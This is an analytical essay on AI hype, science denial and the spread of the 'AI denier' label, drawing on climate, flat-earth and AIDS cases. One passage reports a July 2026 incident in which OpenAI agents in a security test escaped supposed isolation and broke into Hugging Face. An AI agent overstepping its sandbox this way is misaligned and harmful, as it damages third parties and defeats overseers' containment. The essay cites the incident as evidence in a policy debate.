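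In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), Savannah Thais, a researcher at Columbia University, puts much of the blame on AI researchers. Thais explains that even an honest researcher can produce hype by testing a system on tidy data that doesn't resemble the conditions in which people will use it. Thais gives the example of a tool that helped officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, choose which families to investigate for child mistreatment. Two years after the county adopted it, researchers discovered that its reported accuracy was too high and that it made more errors about Black families. Thais also notes that companies advertise a system's accuracy (a high *N*) and then, when it fails, say that a person should have been checking it (which assumes a high *c*).

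Bender and Hanna blame the companies that sell AI more, and have a much lower opinion of the technology. In their Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they say chatbots can't reason and compare them to "enormous Magic 8 Balls". That description is outdated, since models can now finish software tasks that take an expert a week. But their argument about wrongful arrests doesn't depend on it, because police can misuse a face match however good chatbots become.

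*The AI Con* also describes apps that turn an ordinary photo of a girl into a fake nude image, which her classmates can use to bully her. These apps do harm because the images are convincing, and they would do less damage if they worked badly. So "AI is a con" is a good description of only some of the harms in the book.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more impressed by the technology. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people learned to use them. They wrote later that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They expect AI to spread slowly in fields where mistakes are dangerous, and they use Epic's sepsis program as an example of how a model can fail outside its developer's tests. Caution may slow AI down in medicine, but hundreds of hospitals adopted this program before anyone had published a large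 outside test of it, which is awkward for their prediction. *VET* (Morris, 2026), a framework for sorting public claims about AI, treats "AI Normalcy" as a separate position from hype, doom and denial.

Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental effects, and the philosopher Travis LaCroix argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) that the word "AI" covers so many different things that people credit one system with the achievements of another. They give the example of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that anyone who wants to turn a corner on climate change should "lean into AI". The programs that help most with climate research are mostly small predictive models, but the data centers that companies are building mainly serve large language models, which use far more energy. The same confusion can also lead people to judge one system by another's failures.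 Epic's 2018 program is good evidence about how hospitals buy software, but almost no evidence about what a chatbot can do in 2026.

Luccioni and LaCroix sometimes make this mistake themselves. They cite a METR study in which programmers took 19% longer with AI tools as evidence that AI's benefits for workers are doubtful. The study tested only experienced developers using tools from early 2025, and the tools have improved a great deal since.

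Other critics of the industry think this attention to hype is a mistake. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, point out that an unreliable system may suit the people who use it. They discuss the US State Department's use of AI to find foreign students whose visas it might cancel because of their online posts. If the system flags the wrong students, everyone else has more reason to keep quiet. An employer can likewise use a mediocre chatbot to hold down wages, as long as it is cheap enough to be a believable replacement. Telling such buyers that the system makes mistakes won't help if they don't mind the mistakes. Blix and Glimmer don't show that officials want the errors, and they say it hardly matters whether officials believed the hype. But it does matter for the remedy because, unlike a hospital that learns its alarm is poor, a government that benefits from fear has no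 reason to replace the system.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, describes another way a false promise can do harm. In *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he argues that companies trying to build an AI far smarter than people can hurt someone through reckless experiments, even if their goal is impossible.

### Does attention to failure hide other dangers?

People who work on AI safety can object that someone who has heard only about software failures, such as false arrests and missed sepsis cases, will expect AI to become safer as it becomes more accurate. A more accurate hospital alarm may be safer, but an AI that can break into computers becomes more dangerous as it improves. Newton made a similar complaint about skeptics who paid attention only to what AI did badly.

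*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, provides some support for this. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' answers. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from AI with capabilities that could cause mass harm, compared with 12.8% from false or misleading information. Their average severity ratings for the two were almost equal, at 3.49 and 3.44 out of 5. These figures are opinions, and the comparison is imperfect because the first category also includes harm from an AI system's failure.

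A better example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke in during a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. The agents were good enough at hacking to do real damage, and a person who thought of AI only as a bad product would not have expected this.

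Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the break-in was a failure of OpenAI's security. They think that talk of "rogue" agents makes an ordinary corporate failure look like a strange quirk of the technology, and they want courts and regulators to apply the usual rules on negligence and product safety. This is a good answer to who should be held liable. But the agents were still capable, and a company with equally poor security and weaker agents might have had no break-in. The accident required both a capable system and people who trusted their safeguards too much. A company can oversell its own safety measures, even to itself, so the four steps from hype to harm apply to those measures too.

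Thais also objected in 2024 that research on preventing AI from wiping out humanity was attracting massive funding, while groups working on present harms got relatively little. That objection is fair where the two kinds of work compete for the same budget, but they don't always compete. For example, Thais wants outsiders to audit AI systems without taking the developer's word that they work, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports already do something similar for catastrophic risk. Bender and Hanna add that estimates of the probability of doom rest on "fantasy rather than data". The Hugging Face attack weakens that claim because it is data about AI systems escaping their limits, though the attack was a long way from causing extinction.

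### Does talk of extinction make people trust AI too much?

Some critics go further and argue that warnings about extinction themselves cause harm. Luccioni and LaCroix write that "proclaiming that a technology can destroy civilization implicitly certifies its immense power". If people conclude that such a powerful technology must also be good at reading scans or finding criminals, the warnings would encourage them to rely on it too much.

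The weak point is the step from believing AI is powerful to believing it is reliable. A person can think that AI might one day destroy civilization and still not trust it to add up a bill. Fear might make people check its work more carefully. Luccioni and LaCroix offer a theoretical argument and no experiment, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

The dates also count against the claim. The study of fingerprint examiners is from 2012, hospitals began using Epic's program in 2018, and Detroit police arrested Williams in January 2020. Hundreds of industry leaders signed a statement about "the risk of extinction from AI" only in 2023. People had warned about this danger before, but far fewer had heard of it. Evidently, a high match score or a place at the top of a list was enough to make police and examiners trust a computer too much, even without warnings of extinction.

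Extinction talk could still make the problem worse. A researcher could test this by giving some volunteers a warning about extinction and others an unrelated article, then asking everyone to do a task with an AI assistant that is sometimes wrong. If those who read the warning followed more of the bad advice, the critics would be right about *c*. But this experiment would not measure the effect on *N*. A hospital manager who hears that AI may soon outthink humanity might be quicker to buy an AI system, even if the nurses who use it are as suspicious as ever. Researchers would need to study how organizations decide what to buy to detect that effect.

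## What makes doubt into science denial

Science denial means rejecting a well-established finding whatever the evidence, so being wrong isn't enough to make someone a denier. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson illustrates the difference in "Science and Pseudo-Science" (*Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, 2008). A paleontologist who mistakes a dinosaur's thighbone for a mammal's will listen to colleagues, and will probably give way if their arguments are good. A creationist who believes that people lived alongside *Tyrannosaurus rex* protects that mistake by avoiding the arguments that matter most.

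Hansson counts denial as a kind of pseudoscience. Pigliucci (2021), in *Science Denialism Is a Form of Pseudoscience*, sets out Hansson's three conditions for calling a statement pseudoscientific: it concerns a scientific matter, it is too unreliable to trust, and its supporters try to make it look highly reliable. Astrologers and homeopaths meet these conditions by promoting their own theories, whereas deniers attack someone else's. Homeopaths usually say that their remedies fit with ordinary science, but deniers claim that scientists are divided when they aren't. Opponents of relativity were already doing this in the 1930s.

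### Five techniques

In 2007 Mark Hoofnagle, a physiologist who blogged about denial, suggested that people who rejected climate science, evolution or the link between HIV and AIDS all argued in the same ways. Two years later Diethelm and McKee (2009), in *Denialism*, brought his list into a public health journal. They described denial as the use of some or all of five tactics together, to make it look as though there is a real debate. John Cook, a cognitive psychologist who studies climate misinformation, gives the history in *A history of FLICC* (2020). FLICC is an acronym for the five:

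- **Fake experts.** Petitions against climate science list large numbers of "scientists", but Pigliucci notes that many have only a bachelor's degree in science or work in an unrelated field such as dentistry.
- **Logical fallacies.** "The climate has changed before" is true, but it doesn't follow that today's change is natural. Lightning started forest fires long before people did, and arson still happens.
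- **Impossible expectations.** Some deniers object that nobody has accurate temperature records from before the invention of the thermometer.
- **Cherry-picking.** "It hasn't warmed since 1998" was a popular claim for years. 1998 was exceptionally hot because of a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, so a count that starts there hides the long-term trend.
- **Conspiracy theories.** Hansson reports that climate deniers see global warming as a worldwide liberal plot.

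These techniques are warning signs, but they don't prove that the person using them is wrong. Diethelm and McKee concede that real conspiracies happen, and Pigliucci points out that individual scientists cherry-pick too. He thinks the difference is that a scientific community mostly keeps such habits in check.

It can also be hard to tell an impossible expectation from a high standard. In the early 1990s the tobacco company Philip Morris promoted rules for what it called "Good Epidemiological Practice". The rules would not count an odds ratio of 2 or less as strong evidence of a cause. An odds ratio compares the odds of a disease in people exposed to something with the odds in people who aren't, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. Breathing other people's smoke raises the risk of lung cancer by roughly a quarter, which gives a ratio of about 1.25. Researchers could have met a demand for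 bigger or better studies, but only a study that overestimated the effect could have met this one. No epidemiological body would agree to the rules.

### How strong the climate case is

Calling someone a climate denier requires showing that the finding they reject is well established. Cook and his colleagues tried to measure agreement among scientists in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013). They collected 11,944 abstracts of papers published between 1991 and 2011 that matched "global warming" or "global climate change", and rated what each implied about the cause of the warming. Of these, 32.6% endorsed the view that people are causing it, 0.7% rejected that view, 0.3% were uncertain, and 66.4% took no position. Among the abstracts that took a position, 97.1% endorsed it.

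Two-thirds of the summaries took no position, so the team also invited the papers' authors to rate their own work. By those ratings, only 35.5% of papers took no position, and 97.2% of the rest agreed with the consensus.

Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, repeated the exercise for papers from 2012 to 2020. They found 88,125 papers, drew 3,000 at random, and removed 282 that weren't about climate science itself. Only four of the remaining 2,718 were skeptical, which gives 99.85% agreement. That figure counts papers that take no position as agreeing. They argue that people who doubted human-caused warming would be unlikely to keep publishing studies of its effects without raising the question. Without those papers, the figure is 99.53%, so the choice makes little difference.

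They also searched specifically for skeptical papers. They wrote a program to find words unusually common in those papers, such as "cosmic" and "rays", and used it to rank all 88,125 papers. Of the 1,000 highest-ranked, 28 were skeptical, which brought the total from both searches to 31.

Counting papers can't answer someone who thinks that journals suppress dissent. Lynas and colleagues also accept that agreement among scientists doesn't strictly prove anything about the physical world. The stronger case comes from separate kinds of measurement:

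- Laboratory experiments have shown since the 1850s that carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation.
- The extra carbon in the air has the chemical signature of fossil fuels. Coal and oil come from ancient organisms, which took up relatively little of the heavier isotope carbon-13, and its share in the atmosphere has been falling.
- The lower atmosphere has warmed while the stratosphere above it has cooled. Greenhouse gases produce that pattern, but a brighter sun would have warmed both.
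- The Earth is taking in more energy than it gives off, and the gap has more than doubled since the period from 1976 to 1995.

Chemists, satellite teams and oceanographers collect this evidence with different instruments, so a mistake in one kind of measurement would not invalidate the others. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) estimates that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025, compared with the late nineteenth century, and that the rate is 0.27°C per decade, with a range from 0.2 to 0.4. The top of that range is twice the bottom, so a scientist can dispute how fast the world is warming without denying that people are warming it.

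### Doubt as a product

Denial on the scale of the climate dispute usually needs organization. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway showed in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) how a small group of American scientists helped dispute the harm done by tobacco, and later the evidence for global warming. One was Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences. He helped the cigarette maker R. J. Reynolds distribute money for medical research, then helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that attacked climate science.

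Tobacco companies could give governments a reason to wait by keeping people unsure whether smoking was harmful, without convincing anyone that it was safe. The line "Doubt is our product" comes from a 1969 industry memo quoted on Skeptical Science, the website Cook founded. According to Diethelm and McKee, an R. J. Reynolds executive devised a system in 1974 to score scientists by how much they supported the industry. In the 1980s, Philip Morris recruited scientists it called "Whitecoats" to dispute the harm from second-hand smoke, mostly through front organizations that hid the company's involvement.

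Oil companies later did much the same. In 1998 the American Petroleum Institute planned to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views. The scientists would help persuade journalists and the public that the risk of global warming was too uncertain to justify limits on greenhouse gases. ExxonMobil acknowledged human-caused warming in internal documents while it promoted doubt about it in public.

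This history explains where many of the arguments came from, but it doesn't refute them. A scientist can take an oil company's money and still be right about clouds. Most people who say that the climate has always changed have never received money from an oil company, and they may sincerely believe what they say. Executives who privately accept the science but dispute it in public are lying rather than deceiving themselves, and the people in denial are those who believe them.

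### Flat-earthers and the midnight sun

Flat-earth belief doesn't fit this pattern well. Some people make a living from flat-earth videos, but no industry stands to lose billions if people accept that the Earth is round. Anyone can see evidence of the Earth's shape by watching a sunset, so it is also much easier to check than the planet's average temperature, which nobody can see.

Do the Math's *A Theory Gone Flat* (2025) explains that a flat Earth needs a sun fairly close to the ground, because people in different places see it at different heights at the same moment, and some have night while others have day. A little trigonometry shows the trouble this causes. At noon on an equinox, the sun is directly overhead at the equator and 45° above the horizon at latitude 45°, about 5,000 km away. On a flat Earth, the sun would therefore have to be about 5,000 km up. At latitude 80°, some 8,900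 km from the equator, it should then appear at

arctan(5,000 / 8,900) ≈ 29°.

In fact the sun appears at 10°, as it should on a globe. A sun at that height would also never set. Flat-earthers usually picture a disk 40,000 km across with the North Pole in the middle. The farthest point on the rim would be about 30,000 km from a sun above the equator, and the sun would still be about 9° above the horizon there.

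Since neither money nor a shortage of evidence explains the belief, psychologists look at what people get out of holding it. The psychologist Schmid (2023) lists several motives for rejecting science, including vested interests, fear, loyalty to a group, and the wish to see oneself as a nonconformist. The last two seem to fit flat-earthers best. People who believe that every government and space agency is lying can see themselves as among the few who know the truth. Diethelm and McKee noticed that deniers often take their isolation as a sign of courage and compare themselves to Galileo, so being outnumbered can make the belief more attractive. A speaker on Real Science Radio who opposes flat-earth belief said it is "inextricably tied to their identity" for most who hold it, though this is a personal impression rather than a survey result.

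Schmid also cites a 2012 study in which the more strongly people believed that Princess Diana was still alive, the more strongly they believed that she had been murdered. This may mean that the idea of a cover-up matters more to believers than what is being covered up. But such a correlation can also arise if most participants reject both stories, so it doesn't show that many people believe both.

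Will Duffy, a pastor from Colorado, organized a trip to Antarctica in December 2024 so that flat-earthers could test their belief. On the usual flat map, Antarctica is a wall of ice around the rim, and the sun circles above the disk. Antarctica could have no midnight sun on this map, because the sun would move away from each part of the rim for some of the day. On a tilted globe, the sun stays up all day and night there in December. Duffy spent three years preparing and invited 48 people who made online videos about the question. According to IFLScience, four flat-earthers and four "globers" went, and Duffy said beforehand that he would concede that the Earth was flat if the sun set.

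The sun didn't set. Jeran Campanella, a well-known flat-earth YouTuber, had been fairly sure there was no 24-hour sun, and he admitted on the spot he had been wrong. All the flat-earthers on the trip accepted what they had seen, but some disputed what it implied. Now I Know's *The Conspiracy That Led to the End of the World* reports that Austin Whitsitt thought a flat model might still produce the effect, and that Lisbeth Acosta said a 24-hour sun didn't prove the Earth was a globe.

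Acosta had a point that one observation rarely proves a whole theory, but this one did refute the usual flat map. Anyone who still wanted to defend a flat Earth would need a new map that allowed a midnight sun in the far south in December and in the far north in June. They would have to draw that map and test it against everything else people know about the sky, not just say that some flat model might work.

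Many believers who had stayed at home rejected the result altogether. Pidcock, in *When flat earthers and creationists find common ground*, describes how Duffy kept trying to remove their excuses. When people told him NASA would cover the sky with fake clouds, he could only hope for good weather, which he got. Others said he would play a recording made elsewhere, so he broadcast live and replied to viewers' comments. One person claimed somebody had altered Antarctica's time zones, so the group repeated the observation at midnight in Ushuaia, Argentina. Afterwards, some suggested the group had filmed the trip in a studio or a dome, and an Alabama pastor suggested Satan had lit the sky with a fireball. Others accused the flat-earthers who had gone of being part of the plot.

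### A test with four parts

Hansson's account, the five techniques and the Antarctic trip suggest a test. Doubt becomes denial when all four of these are true:

1. The finding is well established.
2. Independent people can check the evidence.
3. The doubter has met that evidence.
4. The doubter names nothing that would change their mind.

Each condition rules out some people who would be unfairly called deniers. Disputing an open question isn't denial, and neither is refusing to take a company's word for results that it won't let outsiders examine. A child who thinks the Earth is flat just hasn't learned otherwise. Someone who rejects a finding but says what would persuade them, as Duffy did about his own belief, risks being proved wrong, which deniers avoid. This last condition is the hardest to judge from outside because people can promise to change their minds and then go back on it, so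 what they do when the evidence arrives is a better guide.

South Africa's AIDS policy under President Thabo Mbeki is a clear case of denial. By 2000 researchers had established that HIV causes AIDS, and laboratories in many countries could check the evidence. Mbeki had met this evidence, because that year he convened a panel that included mainstream scientists as well as dissenters. What would have changed his mind is less clear, since he often said he was only asking questions. But his health minister rejected the evidence that antiretroviral drugs worked and recommended garlic, beetroot and African potato. The government agreed to provide drugs to protect newborn babies only after the country's highest court ordered it to in 2002. *The Subterranean War on Science* (Lewandowsky, Mann and colleagues, 2013) cites an estimate that more than 300,000 South Africans died needlessly.

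The Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren also rejected what most experts believed. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress, and thought that bacteria could hardly survive in the stomach. Marshall and Warren argued that a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, caused most ulcers. Few people had tested the usual view against this alternative, so it was less well established than it seemed. Marshall and Warren also made predictions that tests could disprove. The bacterium should inflame a healthy person's stomach, and killing it should stop ulcers from coming back. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium and within days developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. He was only one person, and gastritis isn't an ulcer, so skeptics had good reason to want more evidence. Trials then showed that ulcers were much less likely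 to return once treatment had cleared the bacteria. Most doctors accepted their view during the 1990s, and Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

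## How AI skeptics came to be called deniers

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, says he first used the phrase "AI risk denier" in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), a paper that classifies the ways a dangerous AI might come about. Other writers have since used "denier" for people who doubt AI's abilities, whatever those people think of its dangers. They have also become more willing to attribute this doubt to the doubters' emotions.

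### A definition borrowed from the climate debate

In a 2021 survey called *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy defined AI risk denial as "denial, dismissal, or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk". He adapted the language that people use about climate change denial. In 2023, he and Vemir Ambartsoumean published a longer survey under the same title.

He then narrowed the charge to people who deny that existing systems carry any risk, which he called "pure denialism". He considered doubt about superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) only skepticism. The evidence of danger from superintelligence is weaker, and nobody can test systems that don't exist. His distinction fits the first condition of the four-part test, that the finding must be well established.

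Yampolskiy doesn't keep to this rule. Right after describing deniers, he gives the example of a 2009 panel convened by AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers. The panel doubted that computers would design ever smarter computers in an "intelligence explosion", and that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Both doubts were about the future, so by his rule the panel's members were skeptics. He also writes that an intelligent person can hardly study the best work on AI risk and remain unconvinced, which implies that few skeptics are well informed.

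His definition also requires a consensus, and he cites open letters signed by thousands of AI practitioners as evidence of one. But in answer to the objection that most AI researchers aren't worried, he says that facts aren't up for a vote, and that 2 + 2 = 5 would be wrong even if every mathematician believed it. That's true, but then contradicting a majority isn't in itself a sign of denial.

Yampolskiy gets around this by counting only specialists in AI safety. He says that knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert on its safety, just as an expert on cement isn't an expert on where to put the emergency exits. This is a fair point, but many people probably went into AI safety because they already thought the danger was serious, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among climate scientists, who can enter their field with no opinion about what is warming the planet.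 Yampolskiy admits that he would gain from the growth of his field, and suggests that juries of scientists from other fields could weigh particular claims.

The 2021 definition also counts as deniers people who accept the danger but don't act on it. By this definition, an AI company whose leaders warn of extinction but carry on as before would be in denial, as would people who laugh at the warnings.

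In their 2023 survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy defined the term differently. They describe a denialist as someone who dismisses the idea that AI is dangerous, or who may call the chance of harm negligible. A skeptic, in their definition, accepts some danger but doubts how large it is and wants more research. Neither definition refers to a consensus or includes an exception for future systems. Someone who studied the case for danger from superintelligence and decided that the chance was negligible would have been a skeptic under the 2021 definition but could be a denialist under the 2023 one. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also promise to "implicitly reveal the motivations" of the critics, but later say they can't in good faith comment on whether a skeptic has an ulterior motive.

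### Seth Baum on useful doubt

In 2018, Seth Baum, director of a think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, had looked at the same history of tobacco and oil to see whether people could use doubt about superintelligence as a political tool. He distinguished intellectual skepticism, which aims at understanding, from politicized skepticism, which people express in public for some other purpose, such as avoiding regulation.

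Baum's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, a Global Catastrophic Risk Institute summary, reports that some people used doubt about superintelligence politically, but far less than in the climate dispute. Nobody was running advertising campaigns against the idea of superintelligence, and only two of 45 projects that aimed to build AGI dismissed the risks.

He did find hints of political motives among AI researchers, some of whom seemed to play down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation and funding. Early AI researchers had made grand promises, and after the critical Lighthill report of 1973, the British research council slashed its support for AI. A researcher who called superintelligence a fantasy might therefore have been trying to prevent another round of hype.

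Baum thought politicized doubt about superintelligence could work even better than the tobacco industry's campaign had. Doctors outside the industry could study the effects of smoking, but many of the people who understand AI best are building it. He compared this to leaving the study of tobacco and cancer to the agronomists who grow the crop. He also expected scientists to find it harder to agree about superintelligence than about the climate, because fairly simple physics explains global warming but not intelligence.

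Unlike Yampolskiy, Baum said there was no consensus on superintelligence, and he took no side on whether the skeptics were right. An honest skeptic can be right and still be useful to a company that wants to avoid regulation. Baum's approach doesn't require settling how dangerous AI is, but it does require evidence of people's motives, which is often missing. For example, Baum thought the psychologist Steven Pinker argued badly about superintelligence, but he knew of no evidence about Pinker's motives.

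### Stuart Russell's three replies

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described how technical audiences respond to warnings about AI in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Russell sorts their replies into three kinds:

- **Denial:** the problem can't be real.
- **Deflection:** the problem is real, but people shouldn't try to solve it, because it's unsolvable or because something else matters more.
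- **An instant solution:** people can just do some simple thing, and the problem will go away.

Here "denial" has its everyday meaning, as when a suspect denies a charge. The word describes the answer people give without implying anything about how they reached it. Russell grants that some of their reasons are substantial.

Russell (2019) is harsher in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article adapted from the book. He complains that a great deal of effort has gone into "various forms of denial". Some of his examples are very weak arguments, such as the claim that superhuman AI is nothing to worry about because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world.

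But Russell also counts an argument by Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, as denial. Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell answers that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, but that this does them little good because they survive only if people allow it. That's a good answer, but any mistake Kelly made was in his reasoning, and Russell doesn't show that he refused to look at evidence.

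Russell also noticed that some AI researchers were dismissing the danger by doubting that AI would ever succeed. In the book he calls this "a kind of denialism" and compares it to a bus driver who is heading for a cliff and assures the passengers that the bus will run out of gas first. His main example is AI100's report on the future of AI, which said that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell took this to mean that AI at or above the human level is impossible. That is a strong reading, because the sentence is about robots and includes the word "probably". The reasoning he objected to resembles the argument that AI is overhyped and therefore harmless, but it relies on a forecast rather than a claim about today's systems. He suspected that these researchers were acting out of tribalism, uniting against what felt like an attack on their field.

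### "Capabilities denial"

A label for people who doubt AI's abilities appeared in a 2023 post, *Capabilities Denial*, on LessWrong, a forum where many users worry about AI risk. GPT-4 wrote nearly all of the post. A user's prompt, included in the post, asked it to argue that it was useful to call people "science deniers" if they claimed that AI was much weaker than it really was. Because GPT-4 was following this prompt, the post isn't evidence that anyone had considered the idea and judged it sound.

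The user's main examples were experts on AI bias, who often think AI is dangerous because it makes mistakes. Yampolskiy's label was for people who think AI is safe, but the user's label also covers people who think it is both weak and dangerous, such as Gary Marcus.

GPT-4 advised readers to stress the consensus among experts. The consensus it described was that AI could become extremely powerful and that its safety matters, but this did not cover what AI could do in 2023. The human user was more careful, writing in the comments that "alignment is still fuzzy enough that there is no scientific consensus". The user therefore thought that methods for answering science denial suited disputes about AI's abilities better than disputes about alignment, which means giving AI the aims that people intend. Yampolskiy had similarly used the word "denialism" only for existing systems in 2021.

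### Flat-earthers or climate deniers?

In 2025 another LessWrong essay predicted that capability denial could become common. It argued that people who dislike AI may come to believe that it doesn't work, and will then ignore warnings that assume it does.

The writer had followed the quarrels among flat-earthers, including the one over the trip to Antarctica, and considered comparing AI skeptics to them. But the writer thought flat-earth belief gave people little except a community and the feeling of knowing a secret. Climate denial seemed a closer match because it also protects a way of life. Someone who wants to drive a big truck without worrying about carbon has a practical reason to doubt global warming, and someone whose job AI threatens has a similar reason to hope it doesn't work.

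The writer admitted that the evidence for this was weak. The main example was Reddit users who insisted that genuine videos of Chinese humanoid robots were AI-generated. Some robot videos are computer graphics, though, and anyone who thinks AI made such a video is crediting it with a different ability. The essay also cited a Pew Research poll in which Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by five to one. The poll shows that many people are worried about AI, not that they think it is weak. The writer also suspected that AI companies were partly to blame for the doubt that some call denial, because people who have heard many exaggerated claims may stop believing the true ones.

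A volunteer for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, commented on the essay. The volunteer often talks with students and strangers about the dangers of AI, and said their most common objection was that AI won't be very powerful. This is only one campaigner's experience, but it's better evidence that people argue AI is harmless because it's overhyped than anything Newton quoted.

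Another commenter applied the comparison to the people who worry that AI could cause extinction. To outsiders, this person wrote, they are the small group with the extreme belief, and they spend much of their time producing evidence for it. Most people never examine that evidence and find it odd that a few people are so worried. How the group looks to outsiders doesn't show whether it's right. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren were also in a very small minority when they blamed bacteria for ulcers, and they were right.

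### Mounk's three forms of denialism

The political scientist Yascha Mounk used the label for a wider audience. Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, complains that the leading American newspapers and magazines publish three kinds of "AI denialism":

- **AI is incompetent.** Chatbots make things up and can't do basic tasks.
- **AI is a "stochastic parrot".** The phrase comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. It means that a language model strings likely words together without understanding them.
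- **AI won't have much impact.** The promised gains in productivity haven't arrived, so people have overstated its effect on the economy.

Mounk calls the claim of incompetence the purest form of denialism, and it's the only one of the three that tests of AI's abilities could settle directly. The "stochastic parrot" claim describes how the systems work. Mounk accepts that language models predict the next word, and disputes only what follows from that. He says some of those who doubt AI's economic effects are distinguished economists, and concedes that productivity gains had not yet appeared. The economists may turn out to be wrong, but they aren't rejecting an established finding by predicting a small effect before any large one has appeared.

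He also dismisses attempts to play down AI as "little more than cope", slang for a comforting story people tell themselves. He then admits that he finds it hard to act on his own belief in AI's importance, which is close to denial as Yampolskiy defined it in 2021. One reader, a programmer who works with AI, replied that "stochastic parrot" was still a fair description, and that it was part of the hype to say brains work in much the same way.

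Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* contains a better comparison with climate denial, because it concerns an argument and not a state of mind, so anyone can check it without guessing at the skeptics' motives. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, which sounds like far too little to warm the planet, but it absorbs heat radiation in a way that nitrogen and oxygen don't. Using "It just predicts the next word" as proof that a language model can't do much is a similar mistake, because the phrase only describes how the model works.

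The same article gives good reasons for distrust. Technology companies spent much of the previous decade promoting cryptocurrencies, and AI executives are building products that they say might destroy the world. The article also points out that Bender's view is largely philosophical. She argues that a system trained only on text cannot "in principle" learn meaning, so no test result could prove her wrong. Her argument is about what meaning is, though it sounds like denial. It becomes a claim about ability only when her readers conclude that a language model can't write working code or pass an exam.

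### Bregman's two charts

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman based his essay *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* on the climate comparison. He wrote that climate denial used to be a problem of the right and that in 2026 "AI denial is a problem of the left". He named the essay after Al Gore's 2006 film, and compared Gore's graph of carbon dioxide with METR's chart of the tasks that AI can complete. By his account, the length of those tasks rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours early in 2026.

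Physicists know that the gas on Gore's graph causes warming, but METR's chart shows only an ability, and concluding that AI is dangerous takes a further argument. Bregman offers several, including ones about biological weapons, attacks on power grids, and governments that no longer need their citizens' work or taxes. A reader could accept every point on METR's chart and still dispute those arguments, but the term "AI denial" covers doubts about either.

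Bregman also accuses skeptics of moving the goalposts, as climate deniers did. In his account, they said first that AI only parrots, then that it can mimic but never reason, then that no serious business uses it, and then that it's all a bubble. But deniers refuse to give up a claim when the evidence goes against it. Changing claims looks bad only if the same person keeps changing the reasons for the same conclusion. Bregman describes skeptics as a group, so he doesn't show that any one of them did this.

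Bregman applies the label most loosely to people who want to stop the building of data centers. He calls this refusal to engage "the left's version of climate denial", because he thinks the centers would be built elsewhere. But some of these people want a halt because they believe AI is powerful and dangerous. They disagree with Bregman about what to do, but may accept everything he says about the technology.

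### Denial as grief

Mounk mentioned "cope" only in passing, but Louis Rosenberg made a similar idea his main explanation. Rosenberg, a computer scientist who runs the company Unanimous AI, argued in a December 2025 guest post for the technology news site VentureBeat that society had fallen into "a collective state of AI denial". Denial is the first of five stages in the well-known account of grief, and Rosenberg thought people were starting to grieve because machines may soon surpass them in intelligence. He called talk of an AI bubble a "societal defense mechanism".

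Others had already suggested psychological causes, but more cautiously. Baum wrote in 2018 that superintelligence might threaten some people's sense of their own worth and so lead them to reject information about it. Russell said only that he suspected tribalism. Rosenberg also presents his idea as a personal belief, but he applies it to the whole public and offers no study of why people doubt AI.

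The explanation also doesn't fit people who sincerely think that chatbots are poor. They have nothing to grieve about, because they don't sense that AI is about to overtake people. Wishful thinking can also lead people to overrate AI, since anyone who has invested in it has reason to hope that it's powerful.

Rosenberg does offer evidence that the doubters are wrong. He cites a McKinsey finding that 20% of organizations already get tangible value from generative AI, and a Deloitte survey in which 85% had increased their spending on AI in 2025. But a bubble would also produce high spending with modest returns. His stronger evidence is that AI can do far more than most computer scientists predicted five years earlier.

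In January 2026, Richard Stevens, a lawyer with a degree in computer science, answered another version of Rosenberg's essay in *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, published in Mind Matters. He objected that Rosenberg accused people of denialism without naming any of them. Rosenberg's VentureBeat post has the same fault, since it refers only to "pundits and influencers". Stevens also objected that Rosenberg had merged denialism with psychological denial, a common reaction to something painful. Either can occur without the other. For example, a person can be in denial about a frightening medical result without campaigning against medicine.

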